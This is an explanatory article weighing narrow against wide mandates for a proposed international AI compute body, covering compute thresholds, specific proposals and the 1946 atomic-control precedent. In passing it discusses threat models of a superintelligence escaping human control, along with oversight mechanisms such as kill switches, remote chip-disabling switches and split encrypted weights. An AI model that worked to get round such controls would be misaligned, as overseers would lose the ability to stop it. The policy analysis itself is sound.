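# Limits on the powers of an international body for AI compute: private data centres, research, enforcement and content

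## Compute, the proposed international bodies and what a mandate is

Compute is the processing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Many researchers and campaigners, and recently some governments, want an international body to oversee it. They usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. They disagree about how much power the new body should have. In some proposals it would license the largest training runs or own the largest computers. In others it would only keep records and write standards. Some advocates of a modest body also want written rules that bar it from controlling privately owned chips, directing research, punishing violators, using force or regulating what AI systems say.

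No international body for AI compute exists yet. An international body has only the powers that states give it, either expressly or, as international courts have sometimes accepted, by implication. Other kinds of AI institution do exist. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, lists a United Nations scientific panel of 40 experts, at work since February 2026, and a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China launched in July with 29 signatory countries. Proposals about compute remain at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of advanced AI in September 2026. They asked UN members only to consider a new body, and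 neither the United States nor China signed.

### Why regulators look to compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers as data passes through the model again and again. Each step of arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Running the finished model takes far less arithmetic per answer, but more than training when added up over all users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Capabilities rose with compute, so a count of operations gives an early signal of what a model may be able to do. The signal is rough because better algorithms get more out of the same arithmetic and some specialised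 models could be dangerous at small scale.

The same paper gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power: 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Outsiders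 still cannot tell from these properties what a given data centre is computing, and Sastry and colleagues concede that finding out requires the owner to monitor and report it.

Companies own most AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A register that listed only owners would miss some of the most important developers unless cloud companies also had to name their customers.

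### What a threshold decides

Most compute rules apply only above a threshold. The threshold may be the total compute used in one training run, measured in FLOP, or the speed of a cluster of chips, measured in FLOP per second. The European Union's AI Act uses a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

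The choice of number matters a great deal, as a short calculation shows. Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100, and suppose a training run achieves 40% of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Then

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds).

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. A run of 10^24 needs about 320, or forty servers of eight chips each. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, the larger cluster draws over 30 megawatts and is an industrial site. The smaller one draws about a third of a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

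Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Those chips would make up at most about 600 clusters of the larger size, or more than 60,000 of the smaller size. The number of private owners the body must deal with therefore depends on the threshold. At 10^26 they are the big cloud companies and a few rich developers, while at 10^24 they could include universities, start-ups and many mid-sized firms.

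Over time, a body cannot set a compute threshold that both keeps its caseload small and continues to cover the same level of capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dated the first known model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with a range from 61 to 528 across its scenarios. The body would have to raise the threshold to keep its caseload small. But the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance has been falling about tenfold every two years, according to figures cited in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, which reach the same result with fewer operations, so the body would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability.

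A developer who spreads the 10^26 run over a year needs only about 8,000 chips. The American order also set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters, which is 100,000 chips at the speed assumed above. A cluster a third that size could have completed a reportable run in three months without being reportable itself.

### The proposed bodies and their powers

Two surveys from 2023 describe the proposed bodies. One, by Ho and colleagues, sets out four types of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers the compute and models they need for safety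 work. In their account, monitoring ranges from self-reporting to checks on whether a state has adopted and applied the rules to inspections of large data centres. They expect agreement to get harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sort 49 proposals into seven models, including forums for political agreement, emergency response and the enforcement of restrictions. They found enforcement proposals particularly widespread. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls for an International AI Agency that sets standards, inspects, and promotes research and access. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes beginning with a more limited body, a consortium that keeps a register of large clusters, studies their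 effects and develops standards for their use.

Both surveys group institutions mainly by purpose, which can hide how much power each one has. For example, an international research institute might be one laboratory among many or a world monopoly. Ranking the powers themselves, roughly by how far each intrudes on an owner's business, is more useful for discussing limits.

| Power | What the body does | Example |
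|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Registers large clusters, their owners and their users | Global Compute Registry (Centre for Future Generations) |
| Set standards | Writes rules for states or firms to adopt | Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) |
| Verify | Checks declarations and promises, by audit or inspection | International AI Agency (Belfield) |
| License | Approves or refuses a training run before it starts | PauseAI's International AI Safety Agency, in Maas and Villalobos |
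| Allocate | Decides who gets chips, or time on them | A possible later organisation to manage access (Centre for Future Generations) |
| Own | Runs the data centres itself | Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium, in Maas and Villalobos |
| Punish | Imposes a cost on a violator or stops the violation | Nindler's enforcement agency, in Maas and Villalobos |

A body can hold a power high on the ladder without holding the ones below it. An international laboratory, for example, may own chips but have no right to inspect anyone else's. Still, fewer proposals include the higher powers. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the measures in eight detailed plans for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, while four require an authority's approval before training and four include switches that can disable chips. The sample leans towards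 strong powers because Koopmanschap and Barten chose plans with substantial verification or enforcement measures. Their tables also do not establish whether a world body or a national government would exercise each power.

### The four exclusions

A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that member states give it in its founding text. A narrow mandate excludes some or all of four powers: control of private compute, direction of research, enforcement, and content regulation. A wide mandate includes several of them. An exclusion clause is the sentence that excludes a power.

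Two of these exclusions remove particular powers. Without control of private compute, the body cannot license, allocate or take over companies' chips, though it might still own some chips itself. Without enforcement, it cannot impose penalties. The exclusions of research direction and content regulation instead rule out a subject, whichever power the body uses. A body with only these two exclusions could still set standards and even issue licences, but it could not set standards for what scientists should study or make a licence depend on the opinions a chatbot expresses.

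Private compute means the AI chips and data centres that companies own or rent. An international body controls private compute if it decides who may have those chips, what they may run on them, or when the chips switch off. Chip registers, reports of training runs and inspections give the body only knowledge, because a company remains as free as before to start its next run. A licensing requirement gives it control, because a run cannot start without a licence. Whether a cap on the size of training runs gives the body control depends on who sets the cap. If states write it into a treaty and apply it at home, a body that checks on them has only knowledge. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the agency itself would adjust the thresholds, which would give it some control over every owner near a threshold.

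Directing research means deciding what other people may study, what methods they may use, and whether they may publish. A body without this power can still do its own research. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, for example, would do a good deal of research but have no authority over other laboratories. Grants and offers of free compute also influence science, but a rule against directing research need not cover them, because scientists can decline them. The distinction between doing research and directing it does not hold if the body has a monopoly. Miotti's consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, alongside a global moratorium on systems above a set amount of compute, so its research would depend on a ban on others doing the same work.

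Enforcement comes after detection and means penalizing a violator or physically preventing the violation. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), IAEA inspectors report to the agency's Board, which may refer a state to the UN Security Council, and only the Council can order sanctions or military action. Export controls on nuclear goods likewise come from states and their Nuclear Suppliers Group, and according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a compute body would depend on states in the same way. Within countries, too, none of the national AI safety or evaluation institutes covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), including Britain's AI Security Institute, has enforcement powers.

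Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, which combines verification by the body with enforcement by states. The body judges whether a state regulates AI adequately and leaves that state to regulate its companies. If a state fails, the body's verdict leads other states to put up trade barriers against it. A switch that disables chips remotely can serve as either control or enforcement. It is control when the body uses it to hold back a lawful run, and enforcement when the body uses it to stop a breach.

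Armed force is the extreme form of enforcement, and a compute body without it would not be unusual. The UN Charter provided for agreements under which states would make troops available to the Security Council, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that states have never concluded one. Lacking armed force is different from having no authority over military AI, because it limits how a body can enforce its rules, not which computers it may inspect. Whitfield's AI Global Authority, another proposal in Maas and Villalobos's survey, would inspect military AI in particular and would need no soldiers to do so. A different body could have the power to fine companies but no right to enter a defence ministry's data centre.

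Content rules govern what an AI system may say or show, such as which political opinions it may voice or whether it may mock a religion. Capability rules govern what the system enables people to do, such as design a pathogen or break into a network, and the safeguards against it. Executive Order 14110 contained a clear capability rule, a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Many safeguards are refusals, which also limit what a model says. A rule that requires a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent still belongs with capability, because it is based on the harm the instructions make possible and not on any view they express. Disinformation is harder to classify. Ho and colleagues count it among the dangers of advanced AI, so a body with a general mandate over AI risks and no exclusion clause could reasonably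 claim authority over it.

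## The case for a narrow mandate

Supporters of a narrow mandate expect a body with fewer powers to reduce more risk, because more states would join it and more companies would let its inspectors in. They also worry about what a stronger body might do. Few of them defend all four exclusions together. Most have designed a body for some purpose and left out the powers they thought would make it fail. The case is therefore made up of separate arguments, each of which supports some exclusions better than others.

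### Sovereignty and participation

A government that joins an international body gives up some freedom of action, and it gives up more if the body can issue orders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the hardware controls that would be most effective for verification and enforcement also raise the most severe political objections. Remote switches on chips, for example, would put part of every country's infrastructure under the control of the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States. Governments elsewhere already worry about American dominance and "AI protectionism".

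Treaty drafters therefore have to choose between many members with light obligations and few members with heavy ones. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw lessons about this trade-off from the history of other international regimes. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) think that competition between states and disagreement over priorities obstruct deep cooperation, and they would rather strengthen existing institutions.

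Light obligations might also make agreement quicker. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). States have occasionally moved that fast. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the convention behind the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in about a month, according to Trager, Harack and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). But Trager, Harack and colleagues also hoped that states would agree on the structure of an AI body within six months of a summit, and three years later there is no such body, so modest powers are evidently not enough to produce a quick agreement.

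Some arithmetic shows what the participation argument depends on. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that risk is spread evenly over frontier compute, meaning the compute behind the most capable models. Then

risk reduction = share of compute covered × cut in risk there × (1 − share of restricted work that moves to non-members).

A narrow body that covers 95% of frontier compute and cuts the risk there by 30% reduces total risk by 28.5%, if its rules are too light to drive anyone away. A wide body with far fewer members that covers 40% and cuts the risk there by 90% reduces total risk by 36%. But if half of the restricted work moves to non-members and is just as dangerous there, the wide body's reduction falls to 18%. The two bodies reduce risk equally when about a fifth of the work moves.

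Some AI compute would probably move abroad to avoid the body's rules. *AI regulation*, an article on regulatory competition, models a game in which a company facing a costly rule either adapts its products or exploits the gaps between jurisdictions. A company cannot easily move a finished data centre abroad, but it can build the next one there unless the body's members also control chip exports.

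The result is even more sensitive to the 30% cut in risk. A body that just keeps records reduces risk only if governments act on them. If the cut were 10%, the narrow body would reduce risk by 9.5%, less than even the wide body that half the work had escaped. Assuming that risk is evenly spread also favours the narrow body, since the 5% outside it might include the most reckless developers.

A body's coverage depends heavily on whether it includes a few large owners, which supports a narrow mandate. If the five American companies that own 71% of all AI compute have a similar share of frontier compute, a body without authority over them could cover at most about 29% of it. Even a 90% cut in that covered compute, with no relocation, would reduce the total by only 26%. The most important question about each power is therefore whether the United States would accept it. It may accept very few.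 The Brussels Times reports that the agreement President Trump reached with technology executives in September 2026 relies mainly on self-regulation.

### Four designs

Trager and colleagues have worked out in detail how an international body could leave most power with states. Under their scheme of jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organization would write minimum standards for civilian AI together with national regulators, and each state would then pass laws that meet them. In the version they sketch, a state would have to license training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the companies that carry out large runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not sell computing time to unlicensed companies.

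The organisation would next examine the state's laws and its regulator's ability to apply them, then decide whether to certify the state. The organisation's staff would not have to enter any company, though a state without enough experts could ask them to monitor its firms. Finally, certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them chips. In aviation, ICAO similarly audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and American regulators can ban the airlines of a state that falls short.

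The trade restrictions come in a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, each state decides for itself whether to adopt them, so each has a reason to let others bear the cost of punishing an offender. The stronger version makes the restrictions a condition of certification, so punishment happens by default and states would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version needs more political will at the start and that the departure of one key market could unravel it. The sovereignty problem remains even when states do the punishing, because a government may dislike a treaty that obliges it to punish its trading partners about as much as one that lets a body punish them. Aviation and shipping offer some evidence on whether such pressure works.

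Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes four institutions and uses access to chips to reward compliance. The first is national regulation, under which developers would notify their government of large training runs and might later need its approval. The second, an International AI Agency, would harmonise those rules and monitor compliance. Under the third, a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not been found to comply with the agency's safeguards. This agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states outside IAEA safeguards. A state could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips soon outclass old ones. The fourth is a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies, which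 would train frontier models itself and might eventually absorb rival projects.

The agency and the chip agreement are fairly narrow in design, though the partnership alongside them is far more powerful. Despite the agency's narrow design, Belfield expects it to consist of American allies without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to existing export controls and Western fears of espionage. This is a serious problem for the participation argument, because a body with modest powers can still fall well short of 95% coverage. The link to chip exports gives the agency much of its influence but may also keep China out. Belfield replies that export controls already deny China the best chips, and that the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access.

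The Centre for Future Generations proposes the most modest of the four designs, an International Compute Governance Consortium. The G7 countries would help found it, but any country could join and share in running it. It would start by collecting data from the owners of large clusters, who would report each cluster's location, computing power and changes of ownership. Owners would also check customers' identities, much as banks do, and report who uses the clusters and for what. The consortium would then study the economic, social and environmental effects of compute, including how unevenly it is distributed around the world, and set thresholds above which training counts as high-risk. After that, it would develop standards for responsible use.

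The Centre also presents this work as the groundwork for a possible later organisation that would manage access to compute. Being open about this may deter some governments from joining the consortium, since those that fear the later organisation have a reason to stay out of the register that would make it possible.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a statement by three of the company's leaders, proposes an international authority with strong powers but a narrow mandate. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute, while smaller models would need no licence or audit. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. It would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and would leave to individual countries matters "such as defining what an AI should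 be allowed to say".

The table shows what each design means for the four powers.

| International body | Control of private compute | Direction of research | Enforcement | Content regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | No; states license runs and data centres | Not among its tasks | No; states restrict trade | Not ruled out; standards could extend to bias |
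| International AI Agency (Belfield) | No; states approve runs and exports | No; it promotes research | No; states withhold chips | Not ruled out; the focus is on security risks |
| Compute consortium (Centre for Future Generations) | Not at first; a successor might manage access | Not among its tasks | No | Not among its tasks |
| International authority (OpenAI) | Yes; it can restrict deployment | Not ruled out | It can impose restrictions, but the statement names no penalties | No; left to countries |

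Most of the exclusions are omissions. Only OpenAI's statement explicitly excludes content, and a body could extend its powers to many of the other areas left out unless its founders wrote clauses excluding them.

The exclusions also protect companies less than they seem to. Under jurisdictional certification, a developer still needs a licence for a large training run, but from its own government instead of the international body. The government cannot waive the licence without risking the country's trade. Supporters can reply that a national regulator is better placed to adapt the rules to local law and to act fast when something goes wrong. That is a good defence of national authority, but keeping private compute free of licensing altogether would require limits on what the body's standards can demand of states, as well as on what its staff can do.

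### Trade secrets

A regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous may need to see its internal workings and how its developer trained it. Developers guard this information closely, and their governments do not want rivals to have it. Both have some reason to distrust international inspectors. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Belfield recounts that American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

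Jurisdictional certification deals with this by keeping the body's staff out of the most advanced companies. Only the national regulator inspects them, acting as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall". Belfield would instead postpone inspection. National institutes would first test models and share results, governments would agree on common safeguards, and the agency would monitor compliance remotely. Only then would inspectors visit the largest data centres, and they might only check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. States also took time with the IAEA, founding it in 1957 but settling its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends on-chip verification, which could certify compliance locally while protecting private data.

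Setting standards can also expose secrets. To choose a sensible compute threshold, the body has to know roughly how capable a model developers can build with a given amount of compute. Trager and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that makes computing ten times as efficient. Its owner would not want an international regulator to know about it, but a regulator who didn't know might set the threshold far too high. Trager and colleagues suggest estimating efficiency from the compute developers used and their models' test scores, which does not reveal the algorithm. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without naming their sources. The researchers expect such procedures to reduce the problem but not fully solve it.

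The firewall makes the body less credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might not inspire the same confidence. A body that relies on national regulators depends on the honesty of the governments that have the most to gain from going easy on their own companies. The need for secrecy limits what the body's staff may see, but the body could still refuse a licence based on a national regulator's report, without seeing the model.

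### Concentrated power

If compute is as important to advanced AI as these proposals assume, whoever controls enough of it has great power over everyone else. Companies and governments would therefore have reason to seek control of a body that could allocate the world's chips or switch them off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that established companies might use central control to shape the rules in their own favour, that authoritarian governments might abuse it, and that academic and open-source research might suffer. Sastry and colleagues also list centralised power as a risk of badly designed compute rules and propose guardrails against it.

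Capture by industry is a particular danger because, as Trager and colleagues point out, a few private organisations employ most of the people who understand frontier models. An international body would need these people's help to write its standards. Narrow powers would limit the damage from capture, though they would not prevent it. If the body only kept a register, companies that captured it could distort the figures, but they could not keep competitors out of the market as they could with a licensing authority.

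In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill weighs this danger but tentatively favours an international project to build AGI, with at least a short-term monopoly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Among the alternatives he considers, regulated private development would be less centralised and so carry less risk of concentrated and abused power. But he argues that a project run by the United States alone would be worse than an international one, in which other members could restrain any single country and make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely.

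The plan includes several checks. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Major decisions would need both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

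A sceptic could object to the voting rules, which would give the United States 52% of the votes. It could make most decisions alone and block any that needed a two-thirds majority. MacAskill accepts this as necessary to get the United States to join. Physical checks would then have to provide most of the restraint on the United States, even though it hosts half the machines.

But power over compute would stay concentrated without an international body. A few companies already own most of the compute, and their governments could take control of it. Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties and puts the allied one first on five, including resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but they compare the right things. Fear of concentrated power is a good reason to deny the body ownership of the largest computers,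 the right to allocate chips, or sole control of a kill switch. It is a much weaker reason to deny it the power to inspect or to impose modest fines, since neither would let it build or run anything.

### Staff and expertise

Running frontier data centres would be a huge undertaking for an international organisation. Belfield projects that a training run of 10^29 FLOP, which may be possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and about 5 gigawatts of power. The investment would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield uses the F-35 fighter programme as one model for a shared project, but that programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. MacAskill lists bureaucracy and poor decisions among the main reasons for hesitation about an international project, and would have the project hire AI companies to do the development.

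Judging research involves fewer buildings, but the people qualified to do it are scarcer. Most of those who could assess a new training method work for the companies whose methods the body would assess. The field also changes quickly, and Ho and colleagues expect an international body to have trouble keeping its standards up to date. An office that had to rule on experiments it did not fully understand could delay good work or approve dangerous work, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which it was doing.

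Licensing training runs is easier if the threshold is high. A small expert staff could examine each of the 30 or so models expected above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, as Trager and colleagues suggest, universities and mid-sized firms might also have to apply, and the caseload would be a strong practical reason to leave licensing to national regulators.

The shortage of experts can also be a reason to centralise work. Trager and colleagues would let small states have the international organisation monitor their companies, because one shared team costs less than dozens of national ones. So limited capacity is a convincing objection to a body that runs data centres or directs research, but not to one that licenses a few dozen of the largest training runs.

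### Speech and other contested subjects

Governments disagree deeply about what people may say, and they will disagree about what AI systems may say. A body with authority over political criticism or insults to religion would have to take sides, and the governments it ruled against might leave or block its other work. Trager and colleagues observe that the European Union, the United States and China already regulate privacy differently, and they think national policy should handle such differences in values. States agree much more about threats to public safety. OpenAI's exclusion of speech follows the same reasoning, and it reduces safety only slightly as long as the clause does not also protect dangerous instructions.

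In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) offer a more general way to decide which subjects need international rules. They ask whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can exploit differences between national rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. They apply these tests to nine policy areas and find that the benefits of international action are strong for the oversight of compute providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and content provenance. The benefits are lower or mixed for chip distribution, bias mitigation, data privacy and data provenance.

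These findings only partly support a narrow mandate. They suggest that the body need not decide who gets chips and can leave disputes over bias largely to national governments. But they also suggest that it should oversee the companies that provide compute, so a clause excluding it from all private data centres would rule out one of the most useful things it could do. A ban on content regulation needs similar care, because a clause covering everything to do with content would prevent the body from setting a shared standard for content provenance. Such a standard would govern how to record where a picture or text came from, including whether an AI system made it, without restricting any opinion.

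## The case for a body with wide powers

Advocates of a wide mandate fear that one project, anywhere in the world, could build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than people at every mental task, and lose control of it, and that everyone would die. On this view, the body succeeds only if it prevents every such project. In the argument from participation, by contrast, risk is spread over compute, so a body helps roughly in proportion to how much compute it covers.

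Suppose, for illustration, that ten projects could build ASI and that each, if nobody stops it, has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 99.9% (1 − 0.5^10), and a body that stops eight of the ten projects still leaves a 75% chance (1 − 0.5^2). If each project instead has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, and stopping eight projects cuts it to 2%. Very intrusive powers are therefore much easier to justify to someone who puts the danger of a single project near 50% than to someone who puts it near 1%.

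The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, makes the fullest case for a body with wide powers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt that developers will learn to give a superintelligence goals compatible with human survival before they build one. They say that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

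A body that can only monitor is also hard to trust because a training run could finish before governments act. A run of 10^26 FLOP that takes ninety days on 32,000 H100-class chips would take nine days on 320,000. Inspectors who noticed it on the second day would have a week to convince their superiors, who would then have to convince governments. If the body's earlier clean reports had falsely reassured those governments and led them to relax their own intelligence work, the world might have been safer without the body.

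### The atomic precedent

American officials faced the same problem with atomic energy. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to draft a policy on international control. Acheson recruited a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It concluded that inspection alone could not make a ban on atomic weapons safe.

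The board started from the fact that most of the steps towards making a bomb are also steps towards running a power station. If nations merely promised not to build bombs, each could lawfully mine uranium, enrich it and stockpile the product, and inspectors would have to guess whether it intended to build a bomb. Each would also suspect its rivals and want large plants of its own in case they cheated. The board thought no inspectorate, however skilled, could withstand that pressure. It also doubted that good scientists would spend their careers policing other people's work, and less able ones might miss new methods.

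It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb material, and do its own research at the forefront of the field. Nations and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as research with radioactive isotopes. Inspection would become much easier, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority's control would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alert the others without gaining a decisive lead.

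*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that the United States would transfer its knowledge and some of its plants to the Authority, and that within some years the country would lose nearly all of its advantages in atomic energy.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for offences such as making a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Members would agree on the penalties in advance, and the permanent members of the Security Council would give up their veto over them. Baruch thought a treaty without sure punishment would be worthless. Acheson objected that punishing a great power would mean war, whatever the voting rules.

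Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that nations first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its uranium. The Soviet Union would also have no veto if a Western majority voted to punish it. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

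Scholars disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among them, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Scholars also disagree about whether any version could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, so the terms may have made no difference, though some historians think Baruch's inflexibility wasted a chance to negotiate.

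The dispute matters for AI because better drafting can fix bad terms but not a rival's determination to have the weapon. Advocates of a wide mandate can point out that a bomb was useful to the country that owned it, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its makers as well, so every government has a selfish reason to hold back. But governments will hold back for this reason only if their leaders believe in the danger. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each could destroy the other, and that a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of the danger.

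The same chips can do harmless and dangerous work, so compute resembles uranium in the way that mattered most to Lilienthal's board. But in 1946 there was no private atomic industry to take over, whereas an authority that owned all the large data centres today would own the computers that much of the modern economy depends on. None of the main AI proposals calls for such ownership.

### One permitted developer

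The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the proposed body closest to the Atomic Development Authority. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, object to schemes that audit an AI system only once it exists. They argue that a model might improve rapidly during training, so its overseers must be able to watch the run and abort it. They conclude that a single secure institution should do all advanced development and that everyone else should stop.

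They suggest two thresholds for training runs outside the consortium. National governments would monitor and audit runs above the lower threshold, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default. They propose that member states make cloud companies block runs that reach 10^24 FLOP. Members would also keep a directory of chips and refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that had not signed or did not comply.

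The consortium's researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They would look for designs whose behaviour they could understand and bound, and would build more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored, could go to prison for leaks, and could not take similar jobs afterwards. Members would share the benefits, starting with tools for narrow scientific problems such as finding medical treatments.

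Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one secretive institution, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They also note that safety research could itself be dangerous. If a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model leaked, others could use it to get much more from a large one. The consortium would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

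They leave aside the political feasibility of the ban, and the technical starting point has worsened since they wrote. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, and published weights can't be recalled by treaty. A consortium started now could at best monopolise future models.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combines the consortium with a worldwide cap on training compute and a rule that developers must show the risks are acceptable before they run critical experiments. The cap is also meant to protect the consortium, since researchers with no competitors are free to wait.

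*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, arranges similar ideas in three phases. First, countries would pass laws and create regulators strong enough to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Then a treaty would keep rivalry between states from undoing those restrictions. It would set up an international safety commission, a tribunal, and a joint laboratory called GUARD, which would train the most powerful models the treaty allowed. In the last phase, scientists would develop ways to measure intelligence and build AI that is safe by design.

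One of the plan's rules bans AI systems from improving other AI systems. To spare ordinary software, the plan applies this rule only to "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a programmer. A commenter on the plan's announcement pointed out that this definition seems to cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. Another doubted that governments could block better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. Both objections are serious because the plan has to keep working through twenty years of research.

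### A pause button in the hardware

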